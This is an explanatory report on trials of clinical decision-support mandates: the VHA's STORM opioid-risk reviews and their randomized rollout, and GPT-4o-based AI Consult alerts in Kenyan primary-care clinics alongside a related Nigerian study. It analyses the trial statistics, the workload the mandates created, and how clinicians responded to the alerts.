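In 2018 the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US government's hospitals and clinics for veterans, ordered its medical centers to review every patient whom a model rated at very high risk from opioid painkillers. It randomized when each center had to extend the reviews to a wider group of patients, who already appeared on the same dashboard with their scores. The trial therefore comes closer than the sepsis studies to measuring what a required response adds to a prediction that clinicians can already see. The hospitals in the sepsis studies did not randomize their rules requiring nurses to act on or check alerts, so those studies can't show whether the rules helped patients.

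### A score for overdose and suicide

The model in the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) estimates the chance that a patient with an opioid prescription will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year. Its inputs include earlier overdoses and suicide attempts, mental illness, addiction, opioid dose, emergency visits and other medical conditions.

*Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* (Chinman, Gellad and colleagues, 2019) describes a dashboard, updated every night, that shows clinicians a patient's estimated risk as a percentage, a category from "low" to "very high", risk factors, protective measures already in place and upcoming appointments. Unlike Epic's sepsis score, the percentage is meant to be read as a probability.

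The developers used records from 2010 and 2011. According to AHRQ's *Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) Shows Promise* (2022), the 100,000 patients with the highest scores, 8.8% of the total, would have included 50.2% of those who went on to have an event. AHRQ also reports 7.9% for false identifications, which fits the other two percentages only if it is the share of event-free patients whom the model would have flagged. If so, about one in eight flagged patients had an event.

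At first, "very high" meant a predicted risk above 16.56%, the top 1% of patients nationally. The trial tested a cutoff of 6.09%, the top 5%. Patients between the two cutoffs had an average predicted risk of about 8%, so even if the predictions were accurate, roughly 11 out of 12 would not have an overdose or suicide-related event that year. A risk of that size is a poor reason to take away someone's pain treatment, but it may be enough reason for a few specialists to review the chart.

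### What the notice required

The order, Notice 2018-08 of March 2018, required each medical center to set up an interdisciplinary team and review all patients in the "very high" category. AHRQ says a team must include a facility leader and either someone from the facility's addiction program or a mental health provider who can get patients into care quickly. Pain specialists, pharmacists, primary care doctors and suicide prevention staff join when a case requires them.

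The team considers the patient's risk, prescriptions and existing protections, then decides whether to recommend others, such as a naloxone kit to reverse an opioid overdose or a referral to a pain specialist. VHA's *National Pain Newsletter* (2018) told staff to document every review in the medical record under a standard title, and to treat STORM as only one part of assessing a patient.

The mandate required a review, but no hard-stop pop-up blocked the prescription, and the team could conclude that nothing needed to change. The team could also plan its work, whereas the nurse in Modesto had to leave other patients to evaluate an alert.

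### Threatening centers with more oversight

VHA also randomized the wording of the notice. Half of the 140 centers received a version with a warning that they would have to write an action plan and accept outside supervision and support if they had reviewed fewer than 97% of the required patients after six months. The other half received the same order without the warning.

*Tracking implementation strategies in the randomized rollout* (Rogal, Chinman and colleagues, 2020) covered 89 centers during the first phase, when only the top 1% of patients needed a review. Although the typical center had only 18 such patients, the median completion rate was 71%, and only 18 centers reached the 97% target. The warning did not help, as 11% of the centers that received it met the target, compared with 30% of the others.

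*Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool* (Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in patients' records across all 140 centers. Patients were significantly more likely to get a review at centers without the warning. Adverse events and deaths did not differ detectably between the two groups.

Rogal and colleagues suggest that staff may have resented the threat, but that chance could also explain the result. Some regional managers had imposed their own oversight on every center in their area, which would have reduced the difference between the two versions.

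Completion was higher at centers where pharmacists had already given clinicians one-on-one training in pain care and opioid safety. It was also higher where staff monitored their progress and adjusted how they worked, or met regularly to share lessons. These are correlations from a survey of one person per center, so well-run centers may have done more of everything. But they suggest that a center with 18 patients to review needed a workable routine more than pressure from headquarters.

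### How the stepped-wedge trial worked

Like SCREEN, the sepsis trial on Saudi wards, this was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every site eventually adopts the change, but in random order. The design suits a health system that has already decided on a policy and can't or doesn't want to withhold it from anyone permanently. VHA randomly divided its centers into two groups of 70 and lowered the cutoff for "very high" risk at a different time in each group.

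| Period | First 70 centers had to review | Other 70 centers had to review |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 to February 2019 | Top 1% | Top 1% |
| February to August 2019 | Top 5% | Top 1% |
| From August 2019 | Top 5% | Top 5% |

The first period shows how much the two groups of centers differed before either adopted the wider mandate. In the middle period, only one group has it, so researchers can compare the two. In the last period, the other 70 centers adopt it too, which lets researchers estimate its effect a second time.

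*Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids* (Strombotne, Legler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 44,042 patients whose risk lay between the top 1% and the top 5%. The control group was the 32,197 patients who entered that range while their center was reviewing only the top 1%. The other 11,845 entered it after their center had expanded its reviews. The researchers followed patients for up to 127 days. They excluded the top 1% because those patients were subject to the mandate throughout, so the trial can't show whether reviews helped the people at greatest risk.

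VHA changed the cutoff without telling the centers. Staff would have seen more names in the "very high" category, and the notice required them to review everyone in it. The trial therefore tested the new label and the mandate together. A doctor who noticed the label might have changed a patient's care without waiting for the team.

### Seven in ten required reviews went unrecorded

| Outcome | Control | Wider mandate |
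|---|---|---|
| Recorded case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Average number of protective measures | 2.65 | 2.99 |
| Any serious adverse event | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Death from any cause | 6.7% | 6.9% |

The mandate led to more reviews. After adjustment, patients' odds of getting one were 5.1 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 7.2), and they received an average of 0.5 more protective measures, such as a naloxone kit, a drug screen or a suicide safety plan.

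But about 70% of the patients the notice covered had no recorded review within the follow-up period. Some may have been reviewed later, or had a discussion that nobody wrote up. A note in the chart doesn't prove much either, as the override reasons in Riyadh suggest. In *Opioid Prescribing and Opioid Risk Mitigation Strategies in the Veterans Health Administration* (2020), Sandbrink, Oliva and colleagues counted all "very high" patients from April 2018 to December 2019, including the top 1%, and found documented reviews for 22,250 of 44,534, about half.

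Workload is the most likely reason for the shortfall. Strombotne and colleagues report that the wider mandate strained clinicians and worsened logistical problems at many centers, which then looked for ways to streamline the reviews. AHRQ adds that coordinating with each patient's other providers was difficult.

The 11,845 patients in the mandate group amount to about 85 per center. If three clinicians each spent 20 minutes per patient (an invented figure), a center would need 85 hours of staff time. It would also have to review control-group patients still above the new cutoff. A large hospital could manage this over several months, but it is a large increase for a team used to a list of 18 patients.

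The adjusted odds of having at least one serious adverse event were almost identical in the two groups (odds ratio 0.995, interval 0.88 to 1.13). The researchers counted nine kinds of event, including overdoses, falls, traffic accidents and suicide-related events. Their table gives a rate of 11.5% instead of 12.2% for both groups, but the groups are equal with either figure.

The trial could still have missed a real reduction. VHA records an event only if the patient comes to VHA for care or tells someone there about it, and patients under review may have had more contact with staff and so had more of their events recorded. For suicide-related events, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.59 (interval 0.33 to 1.05), which is compatible with a large reduction or with none.

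### Why the adjusted death rate fell when the raw rate did not

Slightly more patients died in the mandate group than in the control group, 6.9% against 6.7%. Yet the adjusted odds of death were 22% lower with the mandate (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94). As in SCREEN, both results can be correct because the two groups come largely from different months. These invented numbers show how that can hide a benefit:

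| Patients | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, without the mandate | 8,000 | 480 | 6% |
| Late, without the mandate | 2,000 | 180 | 9% |
| Late, with the mandate | 4,000 | 280 | 7% |

Among patients from the same period, the death rate is 7% with the mandate and 9% without it, an odds ratio of 0.76. Combining the first two rows reverses this result. The combined control group has 660 deaths among 10,000 patients, or 6.6%, slightly below the mandate group's 7%, because it includes patients from a period when the death rate was lower anyway.

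Strombotne and colleagues adjusted for the month, the medical center and each patient's characteristics. Their result implies that, without the mandate, about 8.7% of the mandate group would have died instead of 6.9%.

Later patients may have been sicker because of how the trial enrolled people. On its first day, it enrolled many people who were already in the risk range, all of them in the control group. Many had probably been stable on opioids for years. People who joined later did so because their score had recently risen, perhaps after a new illness or a crisis. The mandate group also had slightly more patients with metastatic cancer (7.0% against 6.1%), but so small a difference can explain only part of the gap.

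The analysis was probably also biased against the mandate, because the researchers stopped following control patients when their center switched to the wider mandate. A control patient who entered a month before the switch was followed for only that month, while patients in the mandate group were followed for the full four months. This makes deaths and adverse events in the control group look rarer than they were.

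### Reasons to doubt the size of the effect

The researchers added mortality as an outcome after the trial had begun and labelled it exploratory. Their reason was sensible, since VHA learns of nearly every death but not of every fall or overdose. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy* (2017), lists adverse events as the primary outcome, and reviews and protective measures as secondary ones. The researchers say they examined no other additional outcomes.

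Still, mortality was one of eleven health outcomes the study tested, counting the nine events and the combined measure. The published confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.007, which narrowly misses the threshold of 0.0045 that a strict correction for eleven tests would require.

The estimated effect also seems too large for the number of reviews. The mandate raised the share of patients with a recorded review by 25.6 percentage points and, if the estimate is right, lowered deaths by about 1.8 points. If the reviews produced the whole benefit,

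1.8 / 25.6 = 7%

of the additional patients reviewed would have died without the review. Their expected death rate was about 8.7% if they resembled the rest of the group, so the reviews would have had to prevent about four-fifths of their deaths. No team of specialists could plausibly do that for people who often had cancer, heart failure or lung disease, most of whom were unlikely to die of an overdose.

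The teams may have reviewed the sickest patients first, and more deaths could be prevented in that group. The "very high" label may also have changed the care of patients who never had a formal review. If neither happened, the true effect is probably closer to the weak end of the confidence interval, where the mandate lowered deaths by about 0.4 points. The reviews would then have prevented around a quarter of deaths among the additional patients reviewed, which is still optimistic but conceivable.

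In the experiment with the notice's wording, centers without the warning carried out more reviews, but their patients did not have detectably fewer deaths. This is a further reason for caution about the main result, but a weak one, because the difference in reviews may have been too small to affect mortality.

In the mandate's favor, the result held when the researchers defined the groups differently, and informal analyses using their originally planned method gave similar results. The effect stayed in the same direction when they restricted the data to particular months. Some of the late centers may have started reviewing the wider group early, which would have made the mandate look less effective than it was. A modest reduction in deaths therefore seems more likely than none, but the 22% figure is weak support for copying the program elsewhere.

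### More deaths after a diagnosis of opioid use disorder

A second analysis of the same trial found harm. Auty, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients*, studied 28,251 patients newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder (opioid addiction). They grouped patients by whether the diagnosing center had already switched to the wider mandate. Rastegar, in *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids*, reports 8,930 patients at centers that had switched and 19,321 at centers that had not.

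The odds of dying within 90 days of the diagnosis were 1.74 times as high under the wider mandate (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.87). Overall, 1.4% of the patients died in that time. From a baseline risk of 1.4%, an odds ratio of 1.74 corresponds to a risk of about 2.4%, or ten additional deaths per 1,000 patients, with a confidence interval of about one to 25. Serious adverse events did not change significantly.

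Among patients who had an opioid prescription in the 90 days before the diagnosis but none in the 90 days after it, the odds of death were 5.87 times as high as in the control group, with a very wide interval of 1.85 to 18.58.

One explanation is that the mandate made doctors nervous about patients with both an opioid prescription and an addiction, and some cut off the prescription abruptly. A patient in withdrawal may turn to street drugs of unknown strength or become suicidal. BCCSU's *Patients may be at higher risk of overdose* describes a study of 14,037 people in British Columbia who had taken prescribed opioids for pain for at least 90 days. Stopping the opioids was associated with a higher risk of overdose, more strongly in people with opioid use disorder.

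VHA knew of this danger. The newsletter that announced the reviews included a warning, attributed to Friedhelm Sandbrink, who then ran its pain program, that forcing a patient to take less could increase the risk. The newsletter also said that patients with opioid use disorder must be handed directly to addiction treatment that includes medication. Rastegar suggests that centers may not have had the resources to support these patients. In a 2019 survey that Sandbrink and colleagues report, 26 centers had nobody on their pain team to assess and treat the disorder.

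The finding comes from a randomized trial, but it is less secure than that suggests because the patients were diagnosed after randomization. If the reviews led teams to recognize addiction in frail patients whose doctors had missed it, deaths among newly diagnosed patients would rise even if the mandate harmed nobody. Sepsis alerts can similarly change who counts as septic, but here the change would make the program look worse.

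Some patients may be in the subgroup whose opioids stopped because they died. A patient who died two weeks after the diagnosis, for example, had little chance to collect another prescription. This applies with or without the mandate and can't by itself produce a difference, but it makes 5.87 a poor estimate of the danger of stopping opioids. The researchers also chose this comparison after the fact.

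Patients on long-term opioid therapy seem to have benefited from the mandate. *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality* (Li, Barr and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 10,685 of these patients in the trial. Under the mandate, their chance of having the opioids stopped was 11.2 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 15.3), and their chance of dying was 3.3 points lower (1.0 to 5.6).

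The mandate therefore did not simply frighten doctors into stopping opioids for everyone. For patients on long-term treatment, a team may have reassured the prescriber that continuing was reasonable, provided the patient had naloxone and regular follow-up. For patients diagnosed with addiction, the team's review may have led the doctor to stop. If so, both results fit the idea that stopping abruptly is dangerous. But the results come from overlapping subgroups of one trial, and the researchers would need to compare what the teams recommended in each group to confirm this explanation.

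### The policy since the trial

VHA kept the mandate. It replaced the original notice with Notice 2019-15 while the trial was still running, and by August 2019 all 140 centers had the 5% cutoff. AHRQ's profile from January 2022 still lists a team review as mandatory for the 5% of patients with the highest scores. It also describes work with the Defense Department to adapt the model for active-duty troops and to pass on their risk information when they leave the military.

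The Department of Veterans Affairs also uses reviews as a performance measure. For fiscal year 2023, it reported the share of veterans with a recent nonfatal overdose whose cases an interdisciplinary team had reviewed, according to the department's inspector general (VA OIG, 2024). The White House drug policy office had asked the inspector general to check the accuracy of this and three other measures. A veteran who has just survived an overdose is a clearer case for review than one with an 8% predicted risk. However, the share of veterans reviewed doesn't measure whether the team's advice helped them.

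Every center now uses the wider cutoff, so VHA no longer has a comparison group without the mandate. It could still randomize what happens after a review. For example, some centers could require the team to arrange addiction treatment before anyone stops a newly diagnosed patient's opioids. This would test the most worrying explanation for the additional deaths.

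## A language model's red alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, software checks a clinician's decisions while the patient is still there. The VHA's teams, by contrast, reviewed patients from a list that a model updated overnight. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the record to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. Because GPT-4o can read free text and reply in prose, the tool can comment on almost any complaint, whereas the alerts in the earlier cases each dealt with one kind of order or one danger.

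Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Penda had already tried rule-based prompts. Adherence to national guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, with help from other quality programs, but the rules covered only some common conditions.

### From a button to an automatic check

The first version of AI Consult, introduced in February 2024, gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button and chose what kind to get. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, put its adoption at about 60% of visits. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months and averaged 21.7%, so the 60% figure probably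 describes the later months or the clinics that used it most.

Clinicians mostly asked about difficult cases and skipped the ones that looked familiar. A button can't help much with familiar-looking cases, because a clinician who has confidently misjudged one sees no reason to click. Obong’o and colleagues recommended an alternative to waiting for clinicians to ask.

Clinicians who asked for the model's advice were not very good at telling good advice from bad. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. The clinician changed nothing in response to the advice in 62% of them. The reviewers considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits, and the clinician adopted at least part of it in 67 of those. In 118 visits, the advice removed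 a risk that the clinician's first notes had contained. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice.

Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 responses and found none harmful. At the 7.8% rate the physicians found, the team should have seen about eight. The two groups probably had different standards, which is a reason for caution about every expert rating of this tool.

The second version, from January 2025, runs without a request. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the model reads the record so far and returns one of three colors:

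- Green means no concern and appears as a checkmark.
- Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical concern and appears as a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing.

A red alert is a soft stop. The clinician must acknowledge it but can then proceed without changing anything, giving a reason, or consulting anyone. If the clinician changes the record, the model checks it again and assigns a new color.

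### Alerts that set off more alerts

Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. In testing, this was too late because clinicians had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running the check at each field solved this problem but created another.

A red alert about the previous step could appear while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes. Clicking to acknowledge it took the clinician out of the notes field, which the software treated as a sign that the notes were finished. It then sent the half-written notes to the model, which could flag them as badly incomplete with another red alert. Acknowledging that one could start the cycle again. Penda's engineers fixed this by no longer letting an acknowledgement trigger a check.

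The requirement to respond caused this fault, since a clinician who could have kept typing would not have triggered the second check. The fault can also make a count of acknowledged alerts misleading, because one unfinished note could have produced several alerts.

Penda set the threshold for a red alert in words, by describing each color in GPT-4o's instructions and adding examples. Unlike a sepsis score, the model's output has no numeric cutoff that a hospital can adjust. The examples made missing vital signs a red alert, because a clinician needs them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. Those alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so the team made the instructions more lenient.

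Some problems appeared only once clinicians used the tool with patients. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Clinicians also waited too long for responses when many used the tool at once, until engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Speed was one reason Penda used GPT-4o instead of a model that reasons for longer.

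### What happened after Penda began coaching

Between January 30 and April 18, 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran without showing its alerts, so Penda knew which ones they would have received. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, but the correct total is probably 39,579. Their paper lists 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it, while OpenAI gives the first number as 20,859, which produces the higher total. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

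Penda's main measure of whether clinicians acted on the alerts was the share of visits "left in red", in which the model's last check of at least one part of the record was still red. In the first weeks, this share was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who were supposed to view and acknowledge every red alert and for clinicians who saw no alerts.

The requirement may not have had a fair test in those weeks, because responses were slow and red alerts did not appear reliably. But Penda's managers read the alerts, thought most of them were good, and concluded that clinicians needed encouragement. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'.

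The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The most responsive tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red. The least responsive tenth improved at first but slipped back, and may have stopped paying attention.

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table covers the weeks after coaching began. Its error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits per error avoided.

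| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the weeks before coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the interval included zero. The larger reduction afterward can't all be credited to the coaching, because Penda was fixing the software's faults at about the same time. Still, a pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge achieved little until someone followed up on what they did next. The rankings resemble the antibiotic trial's peer comparison emails, whose effect lasted longer than that of the required justifications.

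The improvement took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Clinicians avoided one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, so if those medians are close to the averages, each one cost about

13.9 × 3.4 = 47 minutes

of a clinician's time. That seems a fair price for a serious error, particularly as the same minutes also prevented errors of other kinds, but a high one for a trivial error. The ratings don't make clear which was more common. Physicians found a treatment error in about half of all visits even with the tool, and two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

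### Better care or notes that pass

Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the study, while the other group's share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the tool to avoid common mistakes.

Clinicians could also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. A missing pulse reading triggers one, and a clinician can prevent it in three ways. One who hadn't been measuring the pulse can start, which improves care. One who always measured it can start writing it down, which improves the record. Or a clinician can make up a plausible number, which is worse than leaving the field blank. All three turn the alert green, and a physician who reads the record afterwards can't tell which one happened.

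Several results suggest that better note-writing accounts for part of the improvement. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Errors in history and examination, which depend heavily on what the clinician records, fell the most. Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, grade the visits. Its grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. They acknowledge that the gap may be explained by Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Clinicians who have learned to satisfy one language model may also do well with another, and Penda's rankings gave them a further reason to satisfy the tool.

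Some clinicians probably did prescribe differently, rather than only writing longer notes. First checks of the treatment plan also came back red less often, by 10 to 15 percentage points, and physicians found fewer wrong medications. Longer notes may explain part of this, because a fuller note can make a prescription look more reasonable, as an added diagnostic code did for urine tests in the Chicago trial.

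Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. For the choice of tests, however, the error rate was about 30% whatever the color, so a red alert about tests did not help identify the visits with mistakes.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

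Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool. The model had returned several red alerts for that visit, but the clinician was not shown them. In the group with the tool, an infant with low oxygen died after the model had recommended giving oxygen. That visit took place in the early weeks of the study, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts.

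### A trial with 103 clinicians

A larger test of whether patients benefit began on April 22, 2025, four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

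The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harmful events such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

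The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, as they did for the VHA's mandate, but here the reason is probably that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman regardless of the clinician, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it was. The adjustment compares clinicians within the same clinic, and the estimates favored the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but only the adjusted results show that decrease.

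The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference. A large benefit within two weeks is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

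Treatment failure may also be a poor measure of the quality of care in clinics where many patients have infections that clear up without treatment. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%). A clinician who follows a red alert and withholds an antibiotic may therefore leave a patient less satisfied, and if that patient then goes to another clinic, the visit counts as a treatment failure.

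The control group may have had some of the benefit too. All of Penda's clinicians could use the button in 2024. The two studies randomized clinicians separately, so some of the trial's control group had probably spent the spring with the automatic version. If that taught them lasting habits, the difference between the groups would be smaller.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 records and clearly preferred those written with the tool. These records had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating on the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found little change in how clinicians handled particular conditions. Clinicians with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, compared with 79% in the control group. They were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure, start treating it, or refer a malnourished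 child to a nutritionist. Some of these groups were small, so the study could have missed modest improvements.

After adjustment, spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, which is one sign of a real change. The model cost $0.04 per patient. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics, since they prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as before.

### Sound advice that clinicians did not take

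The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel found that clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

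In most of those 716 decisions, clinicians must have followed at least some of the advice, because they followed none of it in only 232 decisions. If the panel approved of all 195 decisions that followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805, or 11%, so changing part of the plan was rarely enough for approval.

When a sepsis alert is wrong six times in seven, a high override rate can reflect good judgment. That explanation is less likely here, because the panel judged nearly all the advice "safe and appropriate". But advice can meet that standard without being necessary. Asking about a family history of asthma is safe and appropriate for almost anyone with a cough, yet a busy clinician may reasonably skip it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that the tool's recommendations help her about half the time and are seldom wrong.

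Njeri's example of a valuable alert was a yellow one, which the tool did not force her to view. It recommended checking the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

The clinician may also know something that the panel doesn't. In the earlier study, one clinician complained about getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. That reason was in the notes, but often the reason won't be. AI Consult doesn't prompt clinicians to give one, so the panel could see that a clinician had disregarded the advice but not always why.

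Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives or enforcement for using the tool, which may explain why so many clinicians only partly followed its advice. It may also explain why visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, though the distributions differed slightly. In the earlier study, clinicians whom Penda was coaching to resolve their alerts took more than three minutes longer. The trial may therefore underestimate both how much the tool can help when clinicians are coached and how much time it adds to visits.

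Both studies compared having the tool with not having it, so neither isolated the effect of the required acknowledgement. Penda could test that effect by showing the same serious concerns as a pop-up to some clinicians and as a bell to others.

### When a physician examines the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, addressed the problem that reviewers see only the notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on every plan, and the worker could then revise it or leave it unchanged. The plans were used only for the study. A physician examined and treated each patient separately, then judged both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which.

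The workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. After 95% of visits, they said the model had helped them provide better care. The physicians who had examined the patients mostly disagreed, finding at least one error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. That difference is uncertain by about three percentage points either way, so a large improvement is unlikely.

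Three academic physicians also reviewed the records of 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the first plan looked especially harmful or the revision made a large difference. The academics found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. With so few patients, chance could explain part of the gap. The academics may also have been right, since they had more training and gave more credit for treating high blood pressure. But the pattern is the same as in Kenya, where people who read the records saw more improvement than there was in patients' outcomes.

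The Nigerian researchers also used laboratory tests as a check. After the model's feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients who didn't have malaria, but more tests for urinary infections and anemia, nearly all of which came back negative. The workers did not detect significantly more disease or treat the three conditions more accurately.

Workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations. Of all the recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the workers followed, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing which to follow. Kenyan clinicians followed red alerts at least partly in 77% of cases, but that doesn't show that requiring acknowledgement works better than leaving revision optional, because an alert can contain several recommendations and red alerts covered only the most serious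 concerns.

In the Nigerian study, workers had to give an explanation only when they reported that the model had made an error. They reported errors after only 0.5% of visits, yet more than half said in a final survey that the model sometimes made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that requiring an explanation discouraged reports. A hospital that requires a reason for every complaint about an alert could lose the kind of comments that helped the Boston team find its broken rules.

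### From a consulting room to a ward

Some of Penda's lessons should apply anywhere. An alert has to arrive before the clinician tells the patient the plan, and answering one alert must not trigger another. Rechecking the record after an acknowledgement is more informative than logging the click, because it shows whether anything changed. A hospital could use the left-in-red rate for this, provided that someone also checks a sample of notes against the patients, since editing the note is often the quickest way to lower the rate.

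Other conditions at Penda would be hard to reproduce. The officer who gets a red alert there has usually taken the history, chosen the drug and written the note, and can fix whatever is wrong. On a hospital ward, several people divide those tasks. A model that reads an unfinished record there could interrupt a doctor about a gap that a pharmacist is about to fill, as Mayo Clinic's medication alert did.

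The number of checks would grow as well. AI Consult returned about 7.5 responses per visit. If staff in a hospital with 400 patients made 20 entries a day in each patient's record (an invented figure), the model would run 8,000 times a day. Even if only one check in 50 returned a mistaken red alert, staff would have to acknowledge 160 of them a day, enough to raise the problem of alert fatigue again.

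Serious outcomes are more common in hospitals, so a trial of whether such alerts help patients can be smaller there. By a standard calculation, detecting a 23% reduction takes less than a fifth as many patients when the outcome affects 10% of them as when it affects 2%.

Both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, and newer models would probably give better advice. That would help most if poor advice is the main obstacle, as the Nigerian results suggest. But if the Kenyan panel is right that nearly all the advice was already sound, a better model would not fix the larger problem, which is that clinicians fully followed only one red alert in five.
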